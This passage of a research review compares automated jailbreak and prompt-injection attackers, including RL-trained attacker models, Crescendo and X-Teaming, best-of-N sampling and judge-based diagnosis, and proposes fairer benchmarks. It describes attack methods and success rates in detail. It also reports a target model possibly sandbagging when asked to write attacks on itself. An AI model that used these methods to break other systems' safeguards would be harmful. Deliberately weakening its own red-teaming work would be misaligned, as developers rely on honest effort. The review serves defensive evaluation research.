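Suppose four attacks earn rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the first attack gets an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6 each. Training then makes text like the first attack more likely and text like the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

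An attacker that always fails would therefore learn nothing if only success were rewarded. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a reward for the attack itself, based on whether it keeps to the goal, follows the instructions and reads coherently. The thinking attacker also gets a third reward for the quality of its written reasoning. The researchers train each multi-turn attacker from one that has already learned to attack in a single message. The multi-turn attacker reads every reply before it writes the next message, and each message earns its own reward.

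GPT-4.1 served as both the target and the judge during training. For the final results, a separate HarmBench classifier labeled which attacks had worked. The table shows each model's ASR against GPT-4.1 before and after training, with the same instructions both times.

| Attacker | AdvBench, before → after | HarmBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 15.8% → 72.5% | 29.0% → 69.5% |
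| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 23.3% → 79.1% | 33.0% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with thinking, one message | 0.0% → 79.1% | 0.5% → 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to five messages | 27.5% → 90.0% | 37.0% → 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, up to five messages | 59.1% → 90.0% | 60.0% → 91.0% |

Training helped every attacker by at least 30 points, and it helped more than conversation did. A trained 14B attacker sending one message beat the untrained version sending five by about 20 points on both benchmarks, even though the untrained version could read the target's replies. For the 7B model, the gap was 45 points on AdvBench and 32.5 on HarmBench.

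The thinking attacker has the largest gain, but mostly because it started near zero. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B typically deliberated at length, recognised that the task was adversarial and declined to write the attack. Training overcame these refusals after around ten steps. A good deal of the 79-point gain therefore comes from willingness to write attacks rather than better reasoning about them.

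After training, thinking gave no clear advantage. The thinking model matched the 14B model on AdvBench and fell between the 7B and 14B models on HarmBench. It also landed between them on average against three targets it had not trained on (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B):

| Trained attacker, one message | AdvBench, average of three new targets | HarmBench, average of three new targets |
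|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with thinking | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.7% | 65.7% |

A 9B model might well have reached the same result without thinking. The evidence is weak, because Qwen3.5 is also a newer generation than Qwen2.5, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't train Qwen3.5-9B with its thinking turned off. They also didn't try a thinking attacker over several messages, and planning may matter more in a conversation than in a single prompt. Still, these results don't support the view of Hagendorff and colleagues that advanced reasoning is essential to a strong attacker, since two models without it learned to succeed on most goals.

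The same paper separates willingness from skill by testing models whose refusals other methods had already removed, and these made poor attackers. An uncensored Qwen2.5-14B with up to five messages succeeded on 52.5% of AdvBench goals and 55.0% of HarmBench goals, slightly less than the ordinary version in the table above. Removing refusals therefore didn't improve this model's attacks, whereas attack training raised the ordinary version's success rates by about 30 points, to 90% and 91%. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit the conclusion to models of roughly the sizes they tested, so it makes the sceptical reading of GPT-Red less likely without ruling it out.

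One of their baselines shows how much a scaffold can help an untrained attacker. Crescendo raised an uncensored GPT-4o's success rate from 11.6% in ordinary conversation to 45.8% on AdvBench, and from 11.5% to 35.5% on HarmBench. A trained 7B model, though probably far less capable in general, succeeded about twice as often as GPT-4o with Crescendo.

Training can also teach different kinds of planning. SEMA, an earlier attacker also trained with GRPO, learned to write all its messages before seeing any reply, while the AdvGRPO attacker adapts to replies. With the same 14B starting model, the two were close on AdvBench against GPT-4.1, at 92.5% for SEMA and 90.0% for the AdvGRPO attacker. Both had trained on AdvBench goals, so HarmBench was the less familiar test. There the AdvGRPO attacker led by 91.0% to 84.5% against GPT-4.1, and its lead was 9 to 10.5 points on the three new targets. Bullwinkel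 and colleagues suggest that an attacker that reads replies relies less on memorised routines and copes better with unfamiliar goals. The two methods also use different rewards, but the HarmBench lead holds for all four targets, which makes this some of the better evidence for adaptation.

### Practice against one opponent

AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a narrow set of framings, the same weakness OpenAI found when it trained against a single target. In samples from the 14B single-message attacker, almost every attack used a fictional scenario. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the model's word choices varied. One made the attacks slightly more diverse but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the other changed almost nothing. The training rewards whichever framing works and adds no reward for finding another. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies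 directly or training against a pool of different targets, and OpenAI's experience favours the second approach.

They also trained attackers and targets in alternation, which seems to work best when neither side wins all the time. When both began untrained, the target soon dominated, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Giving the attacker a head start produced safer targets on average, though results varied a lot between runs. A larger attacker also helped. Targets trained against the 14B attacker failed on 21.2% of WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, compared with 31.7% for those trained against the 7B attacker and 85.9% for the original model.

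### Cost, access and scope

Few organisations could pay for a run like GPT-Red's. OpenAI has an added reason to do so, because it can use the attacks to train its production models. AdvGRPO is a more realistic option for everyone else. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with four A100 processors, plus calls to GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model and the three other targets are small, so nobody yet knows whether such a cheap attacker could learn useful attacks against a current frontier model. If nearly all its early attempts failed, most groups of attempts would contain no successes to learn from.

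OpenAI also has privileged access to its targets. GPT-Red was trained against the company's own models, and the training often gave it their output probabilities and sometimes everything they did after an attack. An outsider would have much less information and might have their account suspended. That is a fair reason not to treat GPT-Red's success rate as an estimate of real-world risk, and OpenAI says that some of its tests overstate the risk because they leave out the safeguards around the model. The access is less of a problem when a developer uses GPT-Red for testing, because the developer should want every advantage. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that attackers can't use it, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating the comparison with GPT-5.5.

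GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injection, which is only one part of red-teaming, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had less practice with images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. Its headline results don't show that it would beat GOAT or X-Teaming at the jailbreaks those systems were built for. AdvGRPO fills part of this gap, but only with small attackers.

Trained attackers have generally transferred poorly, a problem OpenAI tries to address with self-play against many targets. One outside result raises doubts about how well this works. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the largest version, Sol, then failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and on 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's indirect tests. But Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*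 (2026) quotes results from another indirect prompt injection benchmark, on which attackers broke Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

The 3.77% and 20.0% figures are compatible because the first counts single attempts and the second allows 15. Sol's single-attempt rate on the outside benchmark was 3.1%. The lack of progress since GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. GPT-5.5 had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the baseline may already have included some of the benefit. But Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts, so there was still plenty of room to improve.

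The results for Terra and Luna, the smaller versions of GPT-5.6, are even more puzzling. In OpenAI's indirect tests, they did slightly better than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%. On the outside benchmark they did much worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. If GPT-Red's attacks resembled those in the benchmark, the three models should rank in roughly the same order on both tests, but the order is reversed. The most likely explanation is that GPT-Red covers only part of what other attackers try, despite its practice against different targets.

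## How much of the advantage survives equal query budgets and a common judge

Sceptics argue that in many of these results, elaborate attackers win because they get more attempts than the attackers they beat and because a more lenient judge scores them. If so, most of the advantage should disappear once every attacker has the same query budget and the same judge.

A different query budget or judge can reorder a ranking of jailbreak methods. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight methods against three small open-weight models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, with 96.0%, when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when a Qwen3 judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In a check of 50 answers from Vicuna, one of the models, 31 only translated the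 request back into English.

Query budgets also affected which method did better. With Vicuna as the target, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals using five parallel searches, while one that uses a fixed fictional scenario succeeded on 32% using a single response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both methods at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%.

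These are fairly simple attacks. MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, applies similar controls to attackers that plan and adapt.

### Ten interactions instead of fifty

MT-JailBench splits an attack into five parts: an evaluation function (the judge), an overall strategy, a generator that writes each message, a refinement step that rewrites failed messages, and flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo, X-Teaming and three other multi-turn attacks from these parts:

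- Chain of Attack (CoA) writes its messages in advance and tracks how close the replies come in meaning to the goal.
- Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) moves from a harmless request to the harmful one in small, prewritten steps.
- ActorBreaker, which other papers call ActorAttack, plans each conversation around an "actor" connected with the goal.

All five used Qwen2.5-32B to write and refine messages, so a better attacker model can't explain the gaps between them. Each attacked four targets on 159 HarmBench goals, with at most five turns per conversation. The generous setting allowed 50 interactions, each with one message and one reply. The tight setting allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

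Moving from the generous budget to the tight one cut X-Teaming's success rate by 16 to 31 percentage points, including a drop from 56.6% to 31.8% on GPT-5. ActorBreaker's rate fell by 20 to 36 points. Crescendo's barely changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8% on GPT-5.

This makes Crescendo look very efficient, but the generous setting gave it only more retries after refusals and no fresh conversations, while X-Teaming could start again with up to ten different strategies. Crescendo also benefits a lot from restarts, as its original results with ten conversations per goal showed. The budget test shows how much X-Teaming relies on restarting, and the tight setting is the fairer comparison because neither attack could restart.

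### Three judges instead of one

Zhang and colleagues then scored the same attack outputs again, counting a success only when three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, FITD fell from 86.8% to 17.6% and CoA from 92.5% to 49.1%. X-Teaming fell from 87.9% to 72.6%, and Crescendo from 74.2% to 64.8%. The results for GPT-5 show both controls separately and together:

| Attack on GPT-5 | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 interactions | Three judges, 50 interactions | Three judges, 10 interactions |
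|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the final one. Someone reading only the original-style results would have chosen CoA or FITD to test GPT-5, but the results for both depended heavily on lenient scoring.

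However, the judge test probably exaggerates how weak those two attacks are. CoA and FITD were guided by yes/no judges, while the other three attacks used a stricter five-point judge. If an attack stops when its own judge marks a success, FITD may have stopped at answers that the stricter judge would not have counted as successes. It might have scored higher than 17.6% if the stricter judge had guided it from the start. All three judges are also GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share some mistakes.

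A common judge can still bias the comparison between attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets, and the same arithmetic applies to two attackers. Suppose both attackers succeed on half their goals. For one, the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes and mislabels 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the other, the figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases, yet the measured rates differ by 14 points. This could happen if one attack tends to produce incoherent answers that the judge misclassifies as harmful.

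### The ranking with both controls

With at most ten interactions and all three judges in agreement, the results were:

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CoA | FITD | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% | 19.5% |

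With equal query budgets, Crescendo, which uses one fixed strategy, leads on three of the four targets. With the generous budget and the same three judges, X-Teaming led on all four, by 7 to 19 points. Its advantage over Crescendo therefore came largely from trying more plans. Trying more plans is partly what a planner is for, but sceptics are right that X-Teaming needed more attempts to reach its higher success rate.

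The order of the top two, Crescendo and X-Teaming, is uncertain because the gaps between them are small enough to arise easily by chance. Crescendo's leads are 7 to 12 goals out of 159, and X-Teaming's lead on GPT-5 is 11.

GPT-5 was the hardest of the four targets, so X-Teaming's lead there might mean that planning helps more against harder targets. X-Teaming also beat Crescendo on GPT-5 with 50 interactions, and again in a later test with 20, so the lead probably isn't due to luck alone. But with only one target, we can't tell whether the lead comes from GPT-5's difficulty or from something else peculiar to it.

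The later test covers 21 targets, with no restarts and the five-point judge alone. It also includes CrescendoX, an attack that combines parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming. These are the five targets on which the two original attacks did worst on average:

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
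| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 23.3% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 39.6% | 52.2% |
| Average of all 21 targets | 55.5% | 50.7% | 71.0% |

X-Teaming outperformed Crescendo on two of these five targets and almost never succeeded against the two Claude models. Across all 21 targets, Crescendo did better on 13 and X-Teaming on eight. Planning doesn't reliably help more as targets get harder.

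The planners had a clearer advantage on one of the models tested in *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which gave each attacker one attempt per goal and used the same HarmBench classifier as judge. On gpt-oss-20b, ActorAttack succeeded on 40.9% of HarmBench goals and X-Teaming on 36.5%, compared with 10.7% for Crescendo, 3.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 3.1% for PAIR. On Qwen2.5-7B, which was easier to attack, AutoDAN-Turbo led with 71.1%, followed by Crescendo with 64.2% and X-Teaming with 46.5%.

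The results for GPT-5, gpt-oss-20b and the Claude models suggest that which attack works best depends more on the target's particular defences than on how hard the target is overall. He et al. saw a related difference while training their own attacker, which could recover from an early refusal by Qwen2.5-7B but rarely from one by gpt-oss-20b. That attacker, a 3B model trained against its target, reached 82.8% on gpt-oss-20b, about twice the best planner's rate.

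### Swapping the parts

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of an attack matter by replacing one part of Crescendo at a time, with GPT-4o as the target and at most 20 interactions. Replacing its message generator with any of the others reduced success substantially. Changes to refinement and flow control mattered less, though the best versions of each improved the attack.

These results are stronger evidence against elaborate plans than against adaptation. Crescendo's general approach is fixed, but its generator adapts by writing each message after reading the conversation so far. X-Teaming's generator does this too, while CoA, FITD and ActorBreaker write their messages in advance and revise them only after a problem. Crescendo and X-Teaming took the top two places on every target in the controlled ranking.

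Even so, the swaps don't isolate adaptation, because the generators also have different instructions and examples. A cleaner test would make Crescendo's generator write all five messages before seeing any replies. Zhang and colleagues also had to simplify some parts to make them interchangeable. For example, X-Teaming's generator could use only its first strategy, and it may do badly with just one because it was built to follow a varied set of plans.

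A further experiment compared Crescendo with X-Teaming to test whether an attacker needs a pool of strategies. Both attacks used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control and had up to 15 runs per goal. Crescendo's generator kept the same strategy and relied on random sampling for variety, while X-Teaming's used a new strategy in each run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming improved more slowly to about the same level.

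On Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming's opening messages varied more between runs than Crescendo's, with an average similarity of 0.756 compared with 0.784. Over all turns, the average was 0.784 for both methods. X-Teaming's different plans led to different openings, but the conversations then became more alike, perhaps because they all had to reach the same goal.

A red-teamer with few attempts may therefore do better by sampling repeatedly from one good strategy. This doesn't show whether a strategy library like AutoDAN-Turbo's is useful, because X-Teaming writes new plans for each goal and doesn't learn from earlier ones.

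CrescendoX combines Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. It beat both attacks on 19 of the 21 targets, all except the two Claude models. Its average was about 16 points higher than Crescendo's, though it won by only one goal on Gemini 3 Pro, so some of X-Teaming's scaffolding was useful.

The attacks shared a limit of 20 interactions but may not have used equal numbers of them. Crescendo retries a turn only after a refusal, whereas X-Teaming's flow control also retries when the score hasn't improved, so CrescendoX probably used more of its allowance. The same judge guided and scored the attacks, which could also have helped an attack that relies more on its scores.

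MT-JailBench also leaves out prompt-rewriting attackers such as PAIR and TAP. Panfilov and colleagues found that these two generally outscored Crescendo, so Crescendo's strong results compared with other multi-turn attacks don't show that it is the best attacker overall.

### Best-of-N as a baseline

If attempts matter more than skill, an attacker with no skill should do well given enough of them. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested such an attacker on models that are now old. The attacker resends a request with random character changes until a judge reports a success, without learning from the replies. With up to 10,000 attempts per goal, it succeeded on 89% of goals against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People reviewed the flagged answers, so judge errors explain little of these success rates.

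With 100 attempts, best-of-N sampling succeeded on 50% of goals with GPT-4o, at a total cost of about $9. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo achieved 67.3% on the same model with at most ten interactions. Both studies used 159 standard HarmBench goals, but the best-of-N study used a more lenient standard, counting incomplete answers if they were relevant to the request. The model versions and settings may differ, but Crescendo did better with a tenth of the calls. Extra attempts alone can't explain that, and OpenAI's test of sequential queries against best-of-N sampling supports the same conclusion.

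An even simpler baseline resends the request unchanged. Hughes and colleagues found that making random changes to the request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often after 500 attempts on three models. But resending can work well on some targets. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without changes, using their software's default sampling setting. Their Qwen3 judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. None of the eight jailbreak methods had exceeded 30% on the same model and under the same judge, though all of them had far fewer responses to choose from.

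The attempts in a best-of-N baseline have to be genuinely different, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out. If both the request and the target's answer are the same every time, a hundred attempts amount to one. When the attempts do differ, researchers can calculate the success rate at smaller budgets without running the attack again. If *k* of *M* recorded attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* includes at least one success is

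1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With five successes in 100 attempts, the chance is 42% for ten attempts, and the first success comes after about 17 attempts on average. For an attacker that learns from replies, the calculation works only with complete, independent runs, because each attempt within a run depends on the ones before.

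Predicting success at larger budgets is riskier. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the result after several thousand more, with an average error of 4.6 points. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law. Where they can, researchers should measure success at the budget they care about.

A best-of-N success can also come from luck in sampling. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at the normal sampling temperature, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time. Two attackers with the same ASR could therefore differ greatly in reliability, which matters to a developer trying to reproduce and fix a weakness.

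Good attack design and repeated sampling also work well together. A long prefix of example conversations succeeded on only 6.3% of goals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues added it to repeated sampling with random prompt changes, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### TAP against AutoDAN-Turbo

TAP searches afresh for each goal, while AutoDAN-Turbo relies on strategies it has already learned. Zhou and colleagues compared them on 240 HarmBench goals with one judge, and also ran PAIR. The numbers in brackets are all the model calls used to generate and refine an attack, including calls to the attacker:

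| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% (26) | 60% (762) | 67% (8) |
| GPT-4o | 53% (27) | 66% (683) | 76% (6) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% (25) | 88% (632) | 96% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% (25) | 5% (723) | 2% (258) |

AutoDAN-Turbo beat TAP by 7 to 10 points on the first three targets with at most about a hundredth as many calls, not counting the roughly 60,000 used to build its library. With those included, its total calls on those targets would fall below TAP's after 80 to 95 goals and below PAIR's after about 2,700 to 3,300, though it also succeeded more often than PAIR. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used more calls per goal than PAIR even without counting those used to build the library.

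Other comparisons differ on which attacker is stronger. In AutoDAN-Turbo's own evaluation, it was 39 points ahead of TAP on Llama 3 70B after 125 queries, but in the JailbreakSkill study, TAP was 36 points ahead on AdvBench with ten calls per goal. The small budget doesn't obviously explain the reversal, since AutoDAN-Turbo needed fewer than ten calls on three of the targets above. The JailbreakSkill study used newer targets, and a library may become less effective as developers fix the weaknesses it relies on.

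Many comparisons still use unequal query budgets. *DACE* (2026), a paper on safety training, runs PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, each at its default query budget. It attributes the gap between TAP and PAIR to tree search because the two share an attacker model and a judge. If TAP also makes more queries, some of that gap comes from the extra attempts.

### What belongs in the budget

The number of calls to the target is the main constraint on an outsider, who may face rate limits or lose an account. A developer testing its own model pays for all the computation, including the attacker's planning and the judge's scoring. An attacker can be efficient by one of these measures and inefficient by the other, as TAP is, with 762 calls per goal.

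Even the interaction limit in MT-JailBench doesn't count all the work an attack does. In the tight setting, CoA can write three versions of a failed message and send only the best one. Its flow control also gets an extra reply from the target, without the conversation history, to measure how much the earlier turns are helping. It isn't clear that the limit includes this call.

Counting the attacker's tokens matters more when the attacker is a reasoning model. Suppose a reasoning attacker uses 5,000 tokens to write a message and a plain attacker uses 500. Ignoring the target's tokens, the plain attacker can make ten attempts with the same number of tokens. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the plain attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The reasoning attacker would need a 65% chance of success on its single attempt to match that. The reasoning attacker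 could still be the better choice when calls to the target are limited.

The budget should also include one-off work, such as building a library or training an attacker. Researchers can divide this work evenly among the goals they expect to use the result for.

### A fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what each success rate measures and checking the judge separately for each target and attack method. Nguyen and colleagues add matched baselines and results at several budgets. A fair test of planning, reflection or strategy selection would need these and a few further controls:

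1. Give every attack the same attacker model, goals, target version and sampling settings. Allow all of them to restart, and log every call.
2. Include three baselines: the unchanged request, random changes to it, and the same attacker model writing independent attempts without seeing any replies. The third shows what adaptation adds.
3. Plot success against calls to the target and, separately, against total tokens. Include one-off costs and state how many goals share them.
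4. Use one judge to guide and stop every attack, and a different one for the final score. Have people check a sample of answers from each pairing of attacker and target, and resend successful attacks to see how often they work.
5. Remove one component at a time, and spend the calls and tokens this saves on extra attempts. A planner is worth having only if it beats the attempts it replaces.
6. Test several hard targets from different developers, and repeat the complete runs.

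Researchers would need about 550 goals to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between X-Teaming and Crescendo on GPT-5, if they treated the two sets of results as independent. MT-JailBench used 159 goals. Comparing the attackers goal by goal would reduce the number needed, because some goals are easy or hard for every attacker.

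## Whether diagnosing a failed attack improves the next one

Designers of automated attackers use "reflection" to mean scoring how close the last attempt came to the goal, diagnosing why it fell short, or proposing the next attack. One model often does all three in a single reply, so an experiment that removes its reflection may be removing any of them. In MT-JailBench, swapping the refinement step had a moderate effect on success, but the swaps didn't separate the effect of diagnosing a failed message from that of rewriting it.

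*MUZZLE* (2026) shows how diagnosing a failed attack can guide the next one. Its attacker tests web agents with indirect prompt injections. When an agent ignores the injected text and finishes its own task, a judge checks whether the text reached the agent. The attacker rewrites the text if it arrived in full, and puts it somewhere else if it never arrived or was cut short.

The earliest evidence comes from Chao and colleagues, who tested PAIR without its written improvement step. The success rate against Vicuna-13B fell from 93% to 87%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. Removing the example attacks from the attacker's instructions reduced success more, to 76%.

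A difference of six goals in a hundred is weak evidence, even for 2023. PAIR's main results give 88% for the same attacker and target, so two runs of the full method differed by almost as much. PAIR also had few failures to diagnose, because most of its successes came on the first or second query. The ablation removed only the written step, so the attacker still saw the target's reply and the judge's score.

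### Who criticises and who proposes

Kang, Rawls and colleagues separated diagnosing a failed attack from proposing the next one in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. Their targets were tool-using agents in simulated telecom, workflow, customer-relations and coding systems. Attacks were either direct requests for misuse or indirect prompt injections. The judge inspected the simulated system after each attack and counted the attack as successful only if it had achieved its goal there.

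After each failure, a critic writes the diagnosis and a proposer writes the next attack. Either role can go to the target's own session, meaning the conversation in which the attack has just failed, or to a separate session. All the sessions in a comparison run on the same underlying model, so differences in general capability can't explain the results:

| Critic | Proposer | All attacks | Direct misuse | Indirect injection |
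|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

Letting the target's session write the criticism added 5.9 points overall, and more for indirect injections, which depend more on outside documents and tools. Kang and colleagues found a gain for both kinds of attack in all three combinations of model and agent software they tested.

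Its size is less certain. On direct misuse, the three combinations gained 1.0, 9.8 and 5.7 points, but the overall rates differ by only 2.9 points. No single weighting of the three produces both 73.1% and 76.0%, so the two averages may cover different tasks. The paper's appendix also lists several details still to be specified, including the number of tasks, the number of attempts and what the outside critic saw. The last matters most because, if the critic saw only a short summary of the failed run, a fuller log might close the gap without any help from the target.

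### Reading the target's reasoning

A second experiment tested what the target's session has that an outside critic lacks. Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from the critic's context, kept the rest of the interaction, and left the proposals to a separate attacker. Success fell by 6 to 17 points:

| Target | Attack | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct misuse | 42% | 25% |
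| Claude Opus 4.7 | Indirect injection | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct misuse | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect injection | 82% | 67% |

The target, not the attacker, wrote this reasoning while deciding what to do, and it may mention the instruction that took priority or the detail that looked suspicious. The result is therefore not evidence for or against Hagendorff and colleagues' belief that attackers need to be reasoning models. An attacker that was not trained to reason might still benefit from a critic that can read the target's reasoning.

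A developer can normally read its own model's reasoning, but an outsider may get only a summary or nothing. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models an outside attacker who sees the agent's actions and whatever account of its reasoning the provider returns, but not the raw chain of thought. In an indirect injection, the session also belongs to the user, so a real attacker could hardly ask the target why the attack failed. The extra 6 to 17 points, like GPT-Red's privileged access, are therefore useful in a developer's own tests but not in estimates of what outsiders could achieve.

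### Targets that weaken their own attacks

When the target's session also wrote the next attack, success dropped by 17 points, even though the diagnosis came from the same source. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Most of the rise came from GPT-5.1 running in the agent framework OpenClaw, where refusals went from about zero to 84.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused on 71–80% of tasks regardless of which session diagnosed the failed attack and wrote the next one.

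Refusals can't fully explain the drop in success. GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's agent framework refused on only 3.6% of tasks when it proposed attacks on itself, but its success rate still fell from 85.5% to 60.6% on direct misuse and from 66.1% to 44.1% on indirect injections. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model would write attacks that look acceptable but leave out what it had recommended in its own diagnosis. They don't claim that the model intended this.

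Part of the 17 points may simply come from the separate attacker's better working environment, and the reported results don't rule this out. The attacker works in a session set up for attacking, with a record of earlier attempts and results, while the target has to write its proposal partway through a task. One test would be to give a fresh session of the same model the target's full context and ask it for the proposal.

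The penalty was smaller in a follow-up with GPT-5.5 on a selected set of tasks, at 2.4 to 10.6 points. In three of the four settings, the GPT-5.5 target that did both jobs slightly outperformed two separate sessions. The advantage of using the target as critic was more robust, at 5.0 to 11.3 points.

Attackers can also be reluctant when the target is another model, as Qwen3.5-9B was before its attack training. In the PAIR experiments, GPT-3.5 was the weakest of three attackers, with a success rate of 69%, compared with 78% for Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suspected that this was due to its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required format. A developer who has a model red-team itself and finds few weaknesses may therefore have measured the attacker's reluctance rather than the target's robustness. Counting the attacker's refusals separately would catch open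 refusals, but not reluctance that leads to weak proposals.

### More detailed feedback from the judge

A judge can also supply the diagnosis. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built an attacker called JSB around Jev, a judge model that returns probabilities instead of writing an assessment. Jev classifies how the target handled the request, for example by refusing, complying or answering a harmless version of it. It also rates the answer's relevance, specificity and completeness. The score is

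probability that the target engaged with the request × specificity.

Suppose one reply almost certainly complies but stays general, rated 0.9 for compliance and 0.33 for detail, while another is more hesitant but more detailed, rated 0.45 and 0.67. Both score 0.30. An attacker that receives only the score can't distinguish them, although the first reply needs more detail and the second needs less hesitation. JSB's program turns the two ratings into one diagnostic sentence and sends the attacker that sentence, the score and an instruction about which strategy to use next, but not the ratings themselves.

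With ten queries per goal, JSB succeeded on an average of 84.4% of 100 AdvBench goals across five open-weight models, compared with 72.6% for TAP, 59.6% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 58.8% for PAIR. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. JSB reached 19% after ten queries and 31% after forty, while TAP reached 15% and 25%. JSB's six-goal lead at forty queries could easily be chance.

Tan and colleagues report no ablation of the diagnosis, so we can't tell from these results how much it contributes. Unlike TAP, JSB also runs six threads that start from different strategies, switches strategy when a thread stalls, and restarts stalled threads from the best conversation found so far. The two also use different judges to pick the response that counts, with TAP using GPT-4o-mini. A better judge might improve the results without improving the prompts, since Panfilov and colleagues found that the judge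 affects the selection of prompts more than their quality.

The diagnosis is also unlikely to explain most of JSB's lead, because the lead appears so early. If the six threads take turns, the first six queries are all opening attempts, made before any diagnosis. Yet after five queries JSB was already 12 to 14 points ahead of its strongest rival on three of the open-weight models. After ten queries, its lead on those three averaged 11 points. On Claude Haiku 5.5, going from ten to forty queries added 12 points for JSB and 10 for TAP, even though nearly all of JSB's extra queries could use a diagnosis.

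One result suggests that the feedback helps weaker attackers. When Tan and colleagues replaced the Mixtral attacker with the smaller Vicuna-13B, JSB's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. JSB's program determines what is wrong with each reply and what to try next, so the attacker model has less to work out. The fixed strategies could also explain JSB's smaller drop.

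Two ablations from other work suggest how more detailed scoring can help. In *optimize_anything* (2026), a general method for improving prompts and code, an optimiser working on a prompt-writing task reached a given level within 100 trials when it saw separate sub-scores, but took about 600 when it saw only the total. When *Learning to Inject* (2026) removed a learned feedback score from an attacker's reinforcement learning, success fell only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano, but from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, where successes were rarer and the attacker had little other feedback to learn from. Both experiments changed the scoring, and neither added a written explanation of the failure.

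### Learning from failures across tasks

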